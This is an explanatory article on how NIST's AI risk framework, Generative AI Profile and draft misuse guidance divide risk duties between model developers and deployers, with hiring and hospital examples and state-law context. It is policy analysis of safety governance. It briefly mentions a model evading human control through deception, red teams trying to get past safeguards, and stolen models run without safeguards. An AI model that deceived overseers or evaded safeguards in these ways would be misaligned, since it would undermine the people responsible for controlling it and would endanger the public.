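# How NIST guidance divides risk management between foundation model developers and deployers

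## The 2023 framework: every organisation shares responsibility

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is the United States government's agency for measurement science and technical standards. It is part of the Department of Commerce and describes itself as "non-regulatory", meaning that it can advise companies but does not make rules that bind them. Between January 2023 and January 2025, NIST published three pieces of voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) that are relevant when one company trains a general-purpose model and many others build on it, as is now common. They are a framework for AI risk in general, a supplement on generative AI, and a document on deliberate misuse that went through two drafts. A question common to all three is who should deal with a use of the model that the company that trained it could not foresee.

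A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Suppose one company trains such a model on text and sells access to it. A software firm adapts the model into a tool that ranks job applications, and a hospital chain buys the tool to help decide whom to interview. The company that trained the model is the initial developer, and the software firm is a downstream developer. The hospital chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use in a particular setting. The roles can overlap. If the hospital chain trained the model further on its own hiring records, it would also be a downstream developer.

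The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, gave a similar example in comments to NIST. CDT (2024) wrote that a system built only to scan résumés may pose a high risk of employment discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm, whereas a foundation model considered in the abstract may pose an unknown risk of both. The initial developer faces this uncertainty when it releases the model. By the time the hospital chain opens its first application, someone other than the developer could measure the risk of discrimination fairly well.

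### The framework and its parts

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Under the U.S. Code, NIST's director had two years from 1 January 2021 to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", with definitions common to all sectors and no requirement to use particular technology products. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The result was NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency is now revising. The law does not require anyone to use the framework, but a bill proposed by Representative Ted Lieu and drafted in March 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), would require federal agencies to apply it to the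 use of AI.

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, lines of accountability and culture. Under Map, the organisation works out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect, then makes an initial decision on whether to proceed. Measure covers testing and tracking. Under Manage, the organisation ranks the risks, chooses whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept them, and plans its response to incidents.

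NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and the categories into 72 subcategories, each a numbered outcome. The outcome in MEASURE 2.11, for instance, is that fairness and bias are evaluated and the results documented. Most subcategories describe an outcome without naming the company that should achieve it. Organisations do not have to achieve all 72. NIST writes that the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may choose from among the categories and subcategories.

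NIST's *Appendix A* comes closest to a list of duties. It describes the tasks of "AI actors", a term from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for anyone who plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. Development actors provide "the initial infrastructure of AI systems" by creating, selecting, training and testing models. Deployment actors are responsible for "contextual decisions relating to how the AI system is ...". They pilot the system, check that it works with older software, ensure regulatory compliance and evaluate user experience. People with the financial, legal or policy authority to acquire models, products or services from outside handle procurement. Third-party entities are outside suppliers that do some or all of the design and development work. NIST warns that their technology may be opaque and that their risk tolerance may not match the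 buyer's. Testing continues throughout the lifecycle, from validating the model during development to monitoring the system in operation, and no single group is responsible for all of it.

Industry appears to have influenced the wording on development and deployment. BSA (2022), a trade association for business-software companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, asked NIST to add a sentence to its description of development saying that developers provide the initial infrastructure, but deployers are responsible for contextual decisions about use. The task descriptions in the second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), contain neither half of that sentence. The final appendix contains both, almost word for word, with the half on deployers placed under deployment. NIST therefore assigns decisions about context to deployment, which is about as close as it comes to dividing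 the work between companies.

### What each company can see

Section 1.2.1 of the NIST framework, on why AI risk is hard to measure, covers models that pass from one organisation to another. A developer who releases a pre-trained model can see its risks differently from the organisation that deploys it for a specific use. Deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks other than those the initial developer perceived. The two may use different risk metrics, and the developer may not disclose its own. In the hiring example, the initial developer might report how often the model produces abusive text, which would be of little help to a hospital chain that needs to know whether the tool ranks older nurses lower. NIST concludes that all the actors involved "share responsibilities for designing, developing, and deploying a trustworthy AI system".

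NIST added that conclusion and the example of the pre-trained model after the August 2022 draft. In that draft, NIST had already referred to "collective responsibility" among AI actors and to their joint responsibility for deciding whether AI suits a given purpose.

Sharing responsibility is difficult when no organisation sees the whole process. In section 1.2.4 of the final text, NIST acknowledges that organisations developing a system often lack information about how others may use it. In section 5.2, which introduces the Map function, NIST adds that anyone handling one stage often lacks "full visibility or control" over the rest, and that decisions at a later stage can undermine the best intentions at an earlier one.

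The companies also need not agree on how much risk to accept. Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and NIST does not prescribe it (section 1.2.2). Law, regulation or sector norms may set the level. Where they do not, each organisation defines a reasonable level for itself. However, if a system presents unacceptable risk, as when severe harm is already occurring, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage that risk. Short of that point, an initial developer that releases a model has judged it by its own risk tolerance, so the hospital chain cannot take the release as proof that the model's risks are within the hospital chain's tolerance.

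A record of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, could carry information from one company to the next. In section 1.2.3, NIST argues that documenting this risk makes the system provider fully consider the risks of deployment and informs end users of the harm they might meet. MANAGE 1.4, which NIST added after the August draft, also covers residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems". Read literally, though, it calls for the record to exist but does not oblige the provider to share it. MAP 2.2 comes closer to that, since it calls for documentation of a system's knowledge limits that is good enough to help the relevant AI actors make decisions.

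### Outcomes for third-party risk

The three categories that deal directly with what one organisation gets from another are GOVERN 6, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3. The table applies their six subcategories to the hiring tool.

| Subcategory | What the organisation should have | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.1 | Policies on risks from third parties, including infringement of their rights | The software firm and the hospital chain each have rules for buying in AI |
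| GOVERN 6.2 | Contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems | The hospital chain can return to reading applications by hand |
| MAP 4.1 | A documented way to map the technical and legal risks of components | The software firm lists the risks that come with the model |
| MAP 4.2 | A record of internal controls for components, including third-party AI | The software firm records the limits it has put on the model's output |
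| MANAGE 3.1 | Regular monitoring of third-party resources, with documented controls | The hospital chain watches the tool's rankings over time |
| MANAGE 3.2 | Monitoring of pre-trained models used in development | The software firm checks whether a new version of the model changes the rankings |

All six apply to the organisation that brings in something from outside. They apply to an initial developer when it buys data or starts from someone else's model, but they do not cover what it supplies to others. The framework has no matching category for a company whose product becomes another company's component.

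BSA had raised this difficulty in *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), its comments on the first draft. It objected that the core seemed to assume that an organisation could see and control the entire lifecycle. BSA said this left little guidance for a company about to deploy a vendor's system, or for a vendor of general-purpose systems that knew little about its customers' plans. BSA repeated the complaint in September. NIST then added MANAGE 3.2, which helps the buyer, and listed suggested actions under these subcategories in its 2024 Profile for generative AI.

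Responsibility for unplanned uses is harder to assign. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) warned that focusing on a single intended use would miss both benefits and dangers of general-purpose models such as GPT-3. It argued that organisations should identify foreseeable "off label" uses and misuses. NIST's final text partly does this. MAP 1.1 covers "intended purposes" in the plural and other potentially beneficial uses, but has no explicit outcome on misuse. Under MAP 5.1, an organisation estimates impacts from expected use, past uses in similar contexts, incident reports and outside feedback, all of which provide little information about a new use.

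NIST relies on monitoring and response to handle risks that organisations fail to anticipate. MEASURE 3.1 includes tracking these risks based on performance in "deployed contexts", and MANAGE 2.3, another addition after the August draft, calls for procedures to deal with a previously unknown risk once somebody identifies it. Developers still have some responsibility, because NIST's definition of robustness covers uses that nobody initially anticipated, and a robust system should keep potential harm to people low in an unexpected setting. But the deployer is usually closest to an unforeseen use and therefore best placed to notice it.

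### Which company runs the check?

MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, applies to all three companies. One relevant check is whether the tool ranks equally qualified applicants differently by age. The initial developer can test the model for bias in general but does not know that anyone will use it on nurses' applications. The software firm knows the task but not the hospital chain's applicants. The hospital chain has the applicants but may have nobody who can design the test. MEASURE 2.3 calls for measurement under conditions similar to the deployment setting, which suggests that the software firm or the hospital chain should do the check, but it does not specify which. GOVERN 2.1 calls for clear roles "throughout the organization", which covers roles within each company but not the division of work between companies.

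On a strict reading of the framework, all parties should manage risk in the systems they develop, deploy or use, so all three companies should check for age bias. But each company may also choose which subcategories to apply, so all three could follow the framework without any of them checking.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the division of responsibility open. Congress wanted one framework, and NIST made it "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". It has to fit both a manufacturer that trains its own defect detector, and so has no one to divide the work with, and a hospital chain that deploys another company's model. The sensible division also varies among foundation models. BSA urged NIST to "avoid drawing bright lines" because the right allocation depends on the nature of the model and on how far the deployer may customise or retrain it. BSA's members sell software to other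 businesses and would bear any fixed duties for vendors, but the argument is sound, because a hospital chain that retrains the model has created part of the risk itself.

*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, another agency in the Department of Commerce, gives reasons for holding both developers and deployers accountable. Upstream developers have privileged knowledge and may be best positioned to manage certain risks. The actual impact depends on context, which deployers control, and some risks appear only after deployment. NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses and deployers to report actual effects back. It wrote that the allocation of responsibility itself would need elaboration "elsewhere".

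Companies that share a duty, however, tend to leave it to each other. The software firm can assume that a large model developer has already tested for bias, while the developer can assume that anyone who builds a hiring tool will test it for hiring. Both assumptions are understandable, but if both companies make them, nobody tests for bias against applicants. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade body for technology companies, raised a similar concern about the second draft. It complained that because NIST listed evaluators under both design and deployment, it was unclear "which AI actor is ultimately responsible" for evaluating the risks of an application. The final appendix still lists them under both.

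ITI also pressed NIST to recognise that deployers are responsible for much of how people use general-purpose AI. Critics of the developers see danger in shifting responsibility that way. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* that weak oversight and enforcement let developers "essentially pass responsibility" for protecting users to deployers. How to divide responsibility remains an open question, which has left room for other groups to propose answers. In May 2026 the industry coalition CoSAI published its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which includes the complexity of managing vendors among the problems it lists.

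NIST could have been more specific without strictly separating the roles. Microsoft (2022) suggested that it name the core elements for each role. Developers and deployers would both map a system's potential impacts and test its performance. Developers would supply information on performance and the factors that affect use, while deployers would train their staff and learn the system's limits for their chosen purpose. NIST copied a sentence word for word from the same letter, making executives responsible for decisions about AI risk (GOVERN 2.3), but it did not adopt the list of roles. Under Microsoft's scheme, more than one company would have tested the hiring tool. This would have duplicated some work, but that seems a smaller failing than no test. In February 2024, while NIST was working on a companion to the framework for generative AI, the Center for American Progress (2024) asked it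 to use the companion to define the responsibilities of model developers and of first- and third-party deployers.

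## The July 2024 Generative AI Profile: checks for organisations that use others' models

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to the framework, covering models that produce text, images, audio or other content. NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. The profile gave organisations that use someone else's model a much longer list of things to check, but it did not define the separate responsibilities for developers and deployers that the Center for American Progress had wanted.

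A profile applies the framework's functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting, application or technology. This one is "cross-sectoral" because organisations in many industries use the same generative models. In the framework, MANAGE 3.1 is a single sentence about monitoring third-party resources. Under subcategories like this one, NIST lists a little over 200 suggested actions in total, each with an identifier. MG-3.1-005, for instance, is the fifth action under MANAGE 3.1. The prefixes GV, MP and MS stand for Govern, Map and Measure.

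NIST developed the Profile with its Generative AI Public Working Group, which kept to four topics: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). These topics shaped the list of actions. For example, four of the ten actions under GOVERN 6.1, the subcategory on policies for third-party risk, concern content provenance. The Profile lists no actions for 23 of the framework's 72 subcategories, though NIST wrote that it may add some later. These gaps include MANAGE 1.4, on residual risks to organisations that acquire a system, and MEASURE 3.1, on tracking unanticipated risks. Both are among the outcomes most relevant to uses that the initial developer did not foresee.

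The Profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a model presents confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, or outputs that are too uniform
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as over-reliance
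- damage to the integrity of information, including disinformation
- weaker information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

NIST chose risks for the profile that already had empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from future systems. It acknowledged that some generative AI risks are unknown and therefore hard to evaluate. It also listed "unsafe repurposing by humans (adversarial or not)" among the sources of risk, so an unplanned use can count as a risk even when nobody intends harm.

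### Why faults are hard to trace

The value chain consists of the organisations and components between a model's training and its final use. Section 2.12 covers components such as purchased datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries. A supplier may have obtained a component improperly or failed to vet it, and companies further along the chain may be unable to find out.

Ordinary software has the same problem, but NIST gives three reasons why generative AI makes it worse. The training data may be too large for people to vet. Foundation models are so difficult to train that many organisations reuse a small number of them. And companies may build generative AI into many other devices and services. When a system contains many components from different suppliers, a fault can be difficult to attribute to any one component.

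Reuse also spreads faults. In its section on bias and homogenisation, NIST describes foundation models as potential "bottlenecks", or single points of failure for the systems built on them. If forty hospitals use a model that sometimes gets drug names wrong, each hospital sees a few odd results and may blame its own software. The model's developer could spot the pattern, but only if the hospitals reported what they saw. NIST wrote in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, only public databases that decided case by case what to record.

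A buyer cannot rely entirely on published test scores. NIST points out that common benchmark datasets can contain wrongly labelled answers, and that many practitioners consult these benchmarks when choosing a model.

### Who is supposed to do what

NIST lists the relevant "AI Actor Tasks", such as AI Deployment, Procurement or Third-party entities, at the foot of each subcategory. The list applies to the whole subcategory, although some guides to the Profile wrongly describe each action as labelled for developers or for deployers. NIST warns that not every task listed will apply to every action. An action relevant to developers may be irrelevant to deployers. Each organisation decides which actions apply to it, based on its circumstances and its uses of generative AI.

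The tags therefore don't always show who is able to do the work. MAP 4.1 has tags for oversight, monitoring, procurement and third-party entities, but not for AI development. Yet one of its actions, MP-4.1-004, is to document policies for curating training data, which is mainly a job for the company that trained the model. A buyer might count that company as a "third-party entity", but the same tag might also cover a firm that supplies only a software library.

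A more useful way to sort the actions is by who has the necessary access. The grouping in this table is not NIST's own.

| Who can carry it out | Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using a third-party model | GV-6.1-004 | Draw up contracts that specify usage rights, quality standards and security requirements |
| | GV-6.2-003 | Prepare and rehearse incident response plans for third-party technology, and define who owns each function |
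| | GV-6.2-007 | Review vendor contracts, and consider clear assignment of liability and responsibility for incidents |
| | MP-4.1-007 | Re-evaluate a third-party model after fine-tuning or enhancing it |
| | MG-3.1-001 | Apply the organisation's own risk tolerance to third-party models |
| | MG-3.1-003 | Reassess risks for uses that initial testing did not evaluate |
| | MG-3.1-005 | Review the documentation published with the model |
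| Organisations building a model | GV-1.3-003 | Before developing a highly capable model, plan periodic tests of its CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities |
| | MP-4.1-004 | Document policies for curating training data, to the extent possible |
| | MP-5.2-001 | Engage regularly with downstream actors to identify unanticipated impacts |
| Both | MP-4.1-008 | Re-evaluate risks in new domains, and set up warnings that detect such use |
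| | MG-2.3-001 | Maintain procedures for detecting and responding to unanticipated uses |

Most of the Profile's detail on third parties is for organisations that use others' models. Five of the six subcategories discussed earlier (all but MAP 4.2) have suggested actions. Together they have 41, about a fifth of all the actions in the Profile. The Profile has less detail for developers, although GV-1.3-003 anticipates the misuse guidance that NIST was drafting at the same time.

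MP-5.2-001 is the most important action for an initial developer that wants to learn about unforeseen uses, because it has the developer ask the organisations that use its model. Its counterpart, MP-5.2-002, has organisations plan regular engagement with those who supply their data and algorithms. If both sides followed these actions, the hospitals in the example above would have a way to report the problem with drug names. But neither action specifies how often the parties should talk or what they must disclose.

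The Profile also fills a gap that UC Berkeley had pointed out in the framework. Under MP-1.1-003, plans for measuring risk may include "foreseeable misuse, abuse, and off-label use". That subcategory is tagged only AI Deployment, although an initial developer could foresee some of these uses before it had any customers.

### A hospital summarises patient records

NIST's medical example of confabulation is a false summary of patient information that could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or the wrong treatment. A hospital might buy a foundation model and fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller set of its own records. Doctors might then use it to write a one-page summary of each patient's file. The hospital would be both a downstream developer and the deployer.

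Before buying, the hospital reads the model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose, test results and limits (MG-3.1-005). The contract should set quality standards (GV-6.1-004) and can give the hospital the right to evaluate the supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006). Under GV-6.2-007, the hospital would consider who is liable for an incident, including one that results from fine-tuning or a gradual change in the system's performance. It would also request notice of serious incidents involving the supplier's data or systems.

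The profile suggests that the companies agree in writing on which of them is responsible, a question that NIST left open in the framework and does not decide here. That is sensible where both have good lawyers and bargaining power, but a small hospital buying from a very large developer may have to accept the standard terms.

After fine-tuning, the hospital tests the model again (MP-4.1-007) and verifies that the extra training has not weakened its safety controls (MS-2.7-008). If the initial developer tested the model only on news articles and legal documents, MG-3.1-003 also applies, because those tests did not cover summarising patient records. The hospital judges the results by its own risk tolerance (MG-3.1-001), since an error rate acceptable in a meeting summary may be far too high in a list of allergies.

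Suppose a summary states that a patient has no allergies when the file records a reaction to penicillin. The hospital's incident plan (GV-6.2-003) already identifies who should respond, and staff can return to reading files by hand, a fallback NIST mentions in GV-6.2-006. Finding the cause is harder, because the original model may handle negative statements badly, or the hospital may have fine-tuned it on notes that rarely mentioned allergies. NIST observes in MG-3.2-002 that access to the model as it was before fine-tuning helps to separate these influences. If the original model makes the same mistake on the same file, the hospital's fine-tuning is probably not the main cause.

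At that point the hospital can record how it fine-tuned the model, but it also needs facts that only the initial developer has. MG-3.2-003 suggests documenting the sources and types of training data, potential biases in the data, the model's architecture and the training process, including its duration and hyperparameters (the settings that control training). It falls under MANAGE 3.2, which covers monitoring pre-trained models and has tags for deployment, monitoring and third-party entities. NIST notes in its section on privacy that most model developers do not disclose their specific data sources.

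The missing information also affects the hospital's tests. MS-2.11-001 suggests documenting any possible overlap between training data and benchmark data, since a model may score well on questions it was trained on. Without the developer's records, the hospital can only note that an overlap is possible.

The hospital is better placed than the initial developer to notice an unforeseen use. Staff in the emergency department might start using the summaries to decide which patients to see first, although the hospital tested the tool only as an aid to reading files. MP-4.1-008 suggests a warning system for situations like this, where earlier assumptions about the context may no longer hold. The hospital can check its logs and talk to its staff. The developer may see only requests for summaries that look the same as before, or nothing at all if the model runs on the hospital's own computers. MG-2.3-001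 is therefore useful to both organisations. The hospital needs procedures for detecting the new use, and the developer needs up-to-date contact details so that it can warn its customers if it discovers a danger elsewhere.

### Tests that do not match real use

In Appendix A of the Profile, NIST warns that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or mismatched to the setting in which people will use the system. NIST notes, for example, that passing a professional licensing exam designed for humans does not guarantee that a model is valid or reliable in that profession. Laboratory results may also not hold in real use, because small changes in a prompt can alter the output and people use generative AI in many different contexts.

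As with the hiring tool, the initial developer cannot test under the deployer's conditions, but the hospital's own tests may also miss what happens on a busy night. NIST suggests user feedback, field tests that simulate deployment conditions, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It says red teams should have domain expertise and be aware of the social and cultural context. A large hospital could assemble such a team from its own doctors, but a rural clinic might struggle to do so.

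### Comments on the April 2024 draft

NIST released a draft of the Profile on 29 April 2024, along with three other documents. Its notice set a comment deadline of 2 June, less than eight weeks before the final version appeared (NIST, 2024). Commenters included Amazon, the American Bankers Association and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

The clearest request for a division of labour concerned a companion draft on secure software development for generative AI. Livesay (2024) reported in *IBM to NIST* that IBM asked for "a clear delineation of the roles and responsibilities" across that document's practices, and distinguished between AI model providers, AI system producers and AI system acquirers. These correspond closely to initial developers, downstream developers and deployers, so the same scheme would have suited the Profile. In a submission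 before the draft, the Center for American Progress had also wanted NIST to adopt the categories of use that the White House budget office presumed to affect safety or rights, and to write mitigations for each. That would have tied the precautions to what a deployer does with a model.

In other comments, the privacy group EPIC (2024) recommended that NIST treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of the general AI risks in the framework. Garcia (2024), writing for the consumer-rights group Public Knowledge, strongly supported the open, multi-stakeholder process. The software association BSA (2024) had earlier pressed NIST on the roles of developers and deployers. One of its main recommendations this time was that companies should be able to make full legal use of data, including copyrighted material, to train AI.

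The final text partly reflects EPIC's position, because NIST states that the actions in the original framework already apply to generative AI and that the Profile adds to them. NIST acknowledged that developers and deployers may need different actions but did not specify which actions apply to which group. It also did not adopt categories of use with their own mitigations. Organisations set their own risk tiers, and GV-1.3-001 lists factors for them to consider.

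### Legal weight in Texas, but not in Colorado

State law can attach consequences to voluntary guidance, as the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) does. The statute took effect on 1 January 2026 and prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with further daily penalties if the violation continues. A company first has 60 days to fix the problem.

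Under Texas's AI law, a developer or deployer is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the most recent version of the Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) lists substantial compliance as if it were enough, but the company must also find the violation through its own review. Inside Privacy's *Texas Enacts AI Consumer Protection Law* correctly describes both requirements.

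It is unclear what substantial compliance would involve, because the statute does not define it and NIST lets each organisation decide which actions apply. A Texas court might have to decide whether a hospital had complied if it skipped MG-3.2-003 because its supplier would not provide the training details. The question could arise because Texas health-care providers must tell patients when they use AI in relation to their care, although they may delay doing so in an emergency. That duty falls on the hospital, not the company that trained the model. By contrast, a summary that accidentally omits an allergy would not breach the statute's bans on intentional harm.

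Texas also protects a defendant when another person uses its AI system in a prohibited way, whether or not the defendant could have foreseen that use. An initial developer therefore has a defence under this statute when a customer violates it, even if the developer never read the Profile.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a safe harbour based on NIST's framework, but the Act was replaced before it took effect, as Braidwood (2026) recounts in *Colorado's AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189*. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law removes the affirmative defences and the duty to maintain a risk-management programme. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST, so following the Profile gives a company no specific protection under the law.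 The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay them.

Even so, Colorado's law divides the work more clearly than NIST's guidance does. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. Developers must tell deployers the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, the categories of training data, and how to carry out human review. Deployers must notify the people affected and explain adverse decisions. The law largely exempts health-care providers covered by federal privacy law, so most of these duties would not apply to the hospital's record summaries. They would apply to the hospital chain's hiring tool, because the exemption does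 not cover employment decisions.

If the hiring tool discriminated unlawfully, a court would determine the relative fault of the developer and the hospital chain that deployed it. The developer would be liable only if the hospital chain had used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The hospital chain would remain liable for its own conduct, including any use the developer never intended. Contracts could not fully change this, because Colorado voids clauses that protect a developer or deployer from the cost of its own discriminatory conduct. There is an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended.

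## The first misuse draft of July 2024 and the comments on it

NIST released its first draft guidance on deliberate misuse on 26 July 2024, the same day it published the Profile. The draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or AI 800-1, came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then a new unit within NIST. Unlike the Profile, AI 800-1 is mainly for the company that trains a model.

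Both documents came out of Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order on AI. The emphasis on developers also comes from the order, which told the Secretary of Commerce in Section 4.1(a)(ii) to establish guidelines enabling developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, to conduct red-teaming tests. The work had to include guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of these models. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the draft was one of five products the Department of Commerce announced at the order's 270-day mark.

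### Which models and which risks

The institute took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the order. It covers foundation models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and generally learn by self-supervision, for instance by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model that has such a capability still meets the definition if its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests.

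The size requirement is easy to apply, but the one about dangerous performance is not. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, estimated in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the size requirement. They thought that few if any of these models posed serious risks, but that companies might err on the side of caution. They suggested naming some clear cases, such as any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

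The institute defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. AI 800-1 therefore covers unforeseen uses only if they are malicious. It does not cover a summary that accidentally omits a penicillin allergy, or emergency staff who start using summaries to decide which patients to see first, because no one in either case intends harm. For bias, discrimination and hallucination, the institute referred readers to the framework and the Profile.

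Some civil-society groups thought this scope was too narrow. CDT and Data & Society (2024) pointed out that a malicious user can exploit a model's biases, and that sexual images made without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ people. EPIC added that bias can distort the tests developers use to look for misuse. The institute had said organisations should manage these other risks under existing guidance, but deliberate discrimination is both bias and misuse, so it is not obvious which guidance covers it.

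### One company gets most of the tasks

The practices focus on initial developers because the institute believes they have the most influence over a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how it becomes available to others. When a partner shares that influence, such as a cloud provider that leads deployment, the partner has "expanded opportunities and responsibilities" to manage misuse. Downstream developers and deployers also play important roles, but "they are not the focus". The institute encourages them to share information and build safeguards into their own systems, and it asks initial developers to publish the steps these downstream groups should take.

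AI 800-1 assigns work much more clearly than the framework or the Profile does. It has seven objectives and 21 suggested practices for meeting them, nearly all of them for the initial developer. The practices are voluntary, and a developer may meet an objective by other means.

Suppose a company plans to train a model that will be unusually good at writing software. Objective 1 is to anticipate misuse, so under Practice 1.1 the company lists threat profiles, each combining a capability, an actor and a malicious task. One profile might describe a criminal gang with no expert programmers (the actor) that uses the model's skill at finding software flaws (the capability) to shut down a hospital's computers (the task). The company starts with known dangers, such as weapons, cyber attacks and sexual images of children. It also considers asking outside experts to look for gaps in the list, perhaps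 by letting them experiment freely with a model.

Under Practice 1.2, the company estimates the impact if the gang succeeds. It assesses how far the model would increase the scale of the attack, lower its cost or make it more effective, compared with the gang's existing tools. It also estimates how often such gangs might try, and considers protections outside the model. If hospitals keep good offline backups, for example, a cheaper attack may not do much more damage.

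The company has to forecast the model's capabilities before developing it (Practice 1.3). It compares the planned model's characteristics with those of similar models that have already been tested, estimates how the new model will perform, and judges how uncertain that estimate is. The forecast may be unreliable if the earlier models differ greatly from the new one or were poorly tested. If the forecast is uncertain and a significant risk is possible, the company can test the model periodically during development.

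Objective 2 is to plan. For each threat profile, the company decides what level of risk is unacceptable, considering the model's benefits and any legal obligations (Practice 2.1). The institute does not set the level, but it says companies should keep refining their thresholds, for instance when they expect greater benefits, so a company could come to accept more risk from a more useful model. The company then plans its security and safeguards, and what it will do if the risk becomes unacceptable before they are ready (Practice 2.2).

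The remaining objectives follow the model through to release and beyond:

- Objective 3 covers theft, since a thief could run a stolen model without the company's safeguards. The company should adjust or halt development until this risk is within its threshold.
- Under Objective 4, the company measures the model's dangerous capabilities, using safe substitute tasks where necessary, and has independent red teams try to get past the safeguards.
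- Objective 5 is to widen access only when the risk is at least within the company's tolerance, preferably with a margin of safety.
- After release, the company monitors for misuse, responds to incidents, and protects employees and outside researchers who report problems (Objective 6).
- Objective 7 covers transparency reports, disclosure to people who can hold the company to account, and reports to public incident databases.

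### The limits of foresight

Before setting out these objectives, the institute lists seven difficulties in identifying and measuring misuse risk. The first is that people can apply foundation models across many domains, "including domains not explicitly considered by the developer", which makes it hard to anticipate how someone might misuse them.

That difficulty affects much more than Practice 1.1, because the company sets its thresholds and chooses its tests profile by profile. If nobody thinks of a misuse at the start, the company may have no threshold for it and no test that would reveal it. The forecast in Practice 1.3 is also difficult. The institute acknowledges that the effect of scale on performance is hard to predict, and that a model's results on one task may be a poor guide to its results on another that seems related. Impact is uncertain too, since an attack may require equipment,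 distribution or other physical steps that a test of the model leaves out.

The institute does not expect developers to foresee every misuse. Their list of threat profiles need only cover "significant" misuses, and under Practice 6.2 they should also plan for plausible new ones after release. If someone misuses the model in a way that was not on the list, the developer is still supposed to look for signs of it and respond. In the framework, by contrast, the deployer is usually best placed to notice an unforeseen use.

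The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned whether one process suits every kind of misuse. Its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Omaar, 2024) recommended separating predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. The distinction is useful because a developer can expect that a model good at designing medicines might also help to design poisons, and can test for that in advance, but would find it much harder to list everything a scammer might do with a chatbot. Omaar also wanted the institute to address networks of AI agents, in which one misuse can cascade, and to include a mechanism for reporting incidents after release. Practice 7.3 already covers reports to incident databases, though it lets each developer define which events to report.

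Comments from CDT and Data & Society suggest that the two kinds of risk are not sharply distinct. The two groups argued that even apparently technical harms, such as biological weapons or cyber attacks, depend on who the attackers are, what motivates them and how vulnerable society is. They recommended that developers consult social scientists, public-health specialists and likely victims as well as technical experts, because a red team of elite hackers might overlook simple phishing emails.

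### Practices without an agreed method

SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, objected that technical guidance for achieving the objectives did not yet exist. It asked NIST to provide guidance for each practice, or to label the practice "aspirational" and indicate when guidance might follow. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, wanted NIST to recommend research into safety protocols instead of assuming that developers could apply protocols nobody had established. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses, complained that the draft lacked specific guidance for conducting red-teaming, even though the executive order had called for it. Practice 4.2 has nine recommendations on red-teaming, but they mostly describe the qualities of a good exercise, such as independence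 and adequate resources.

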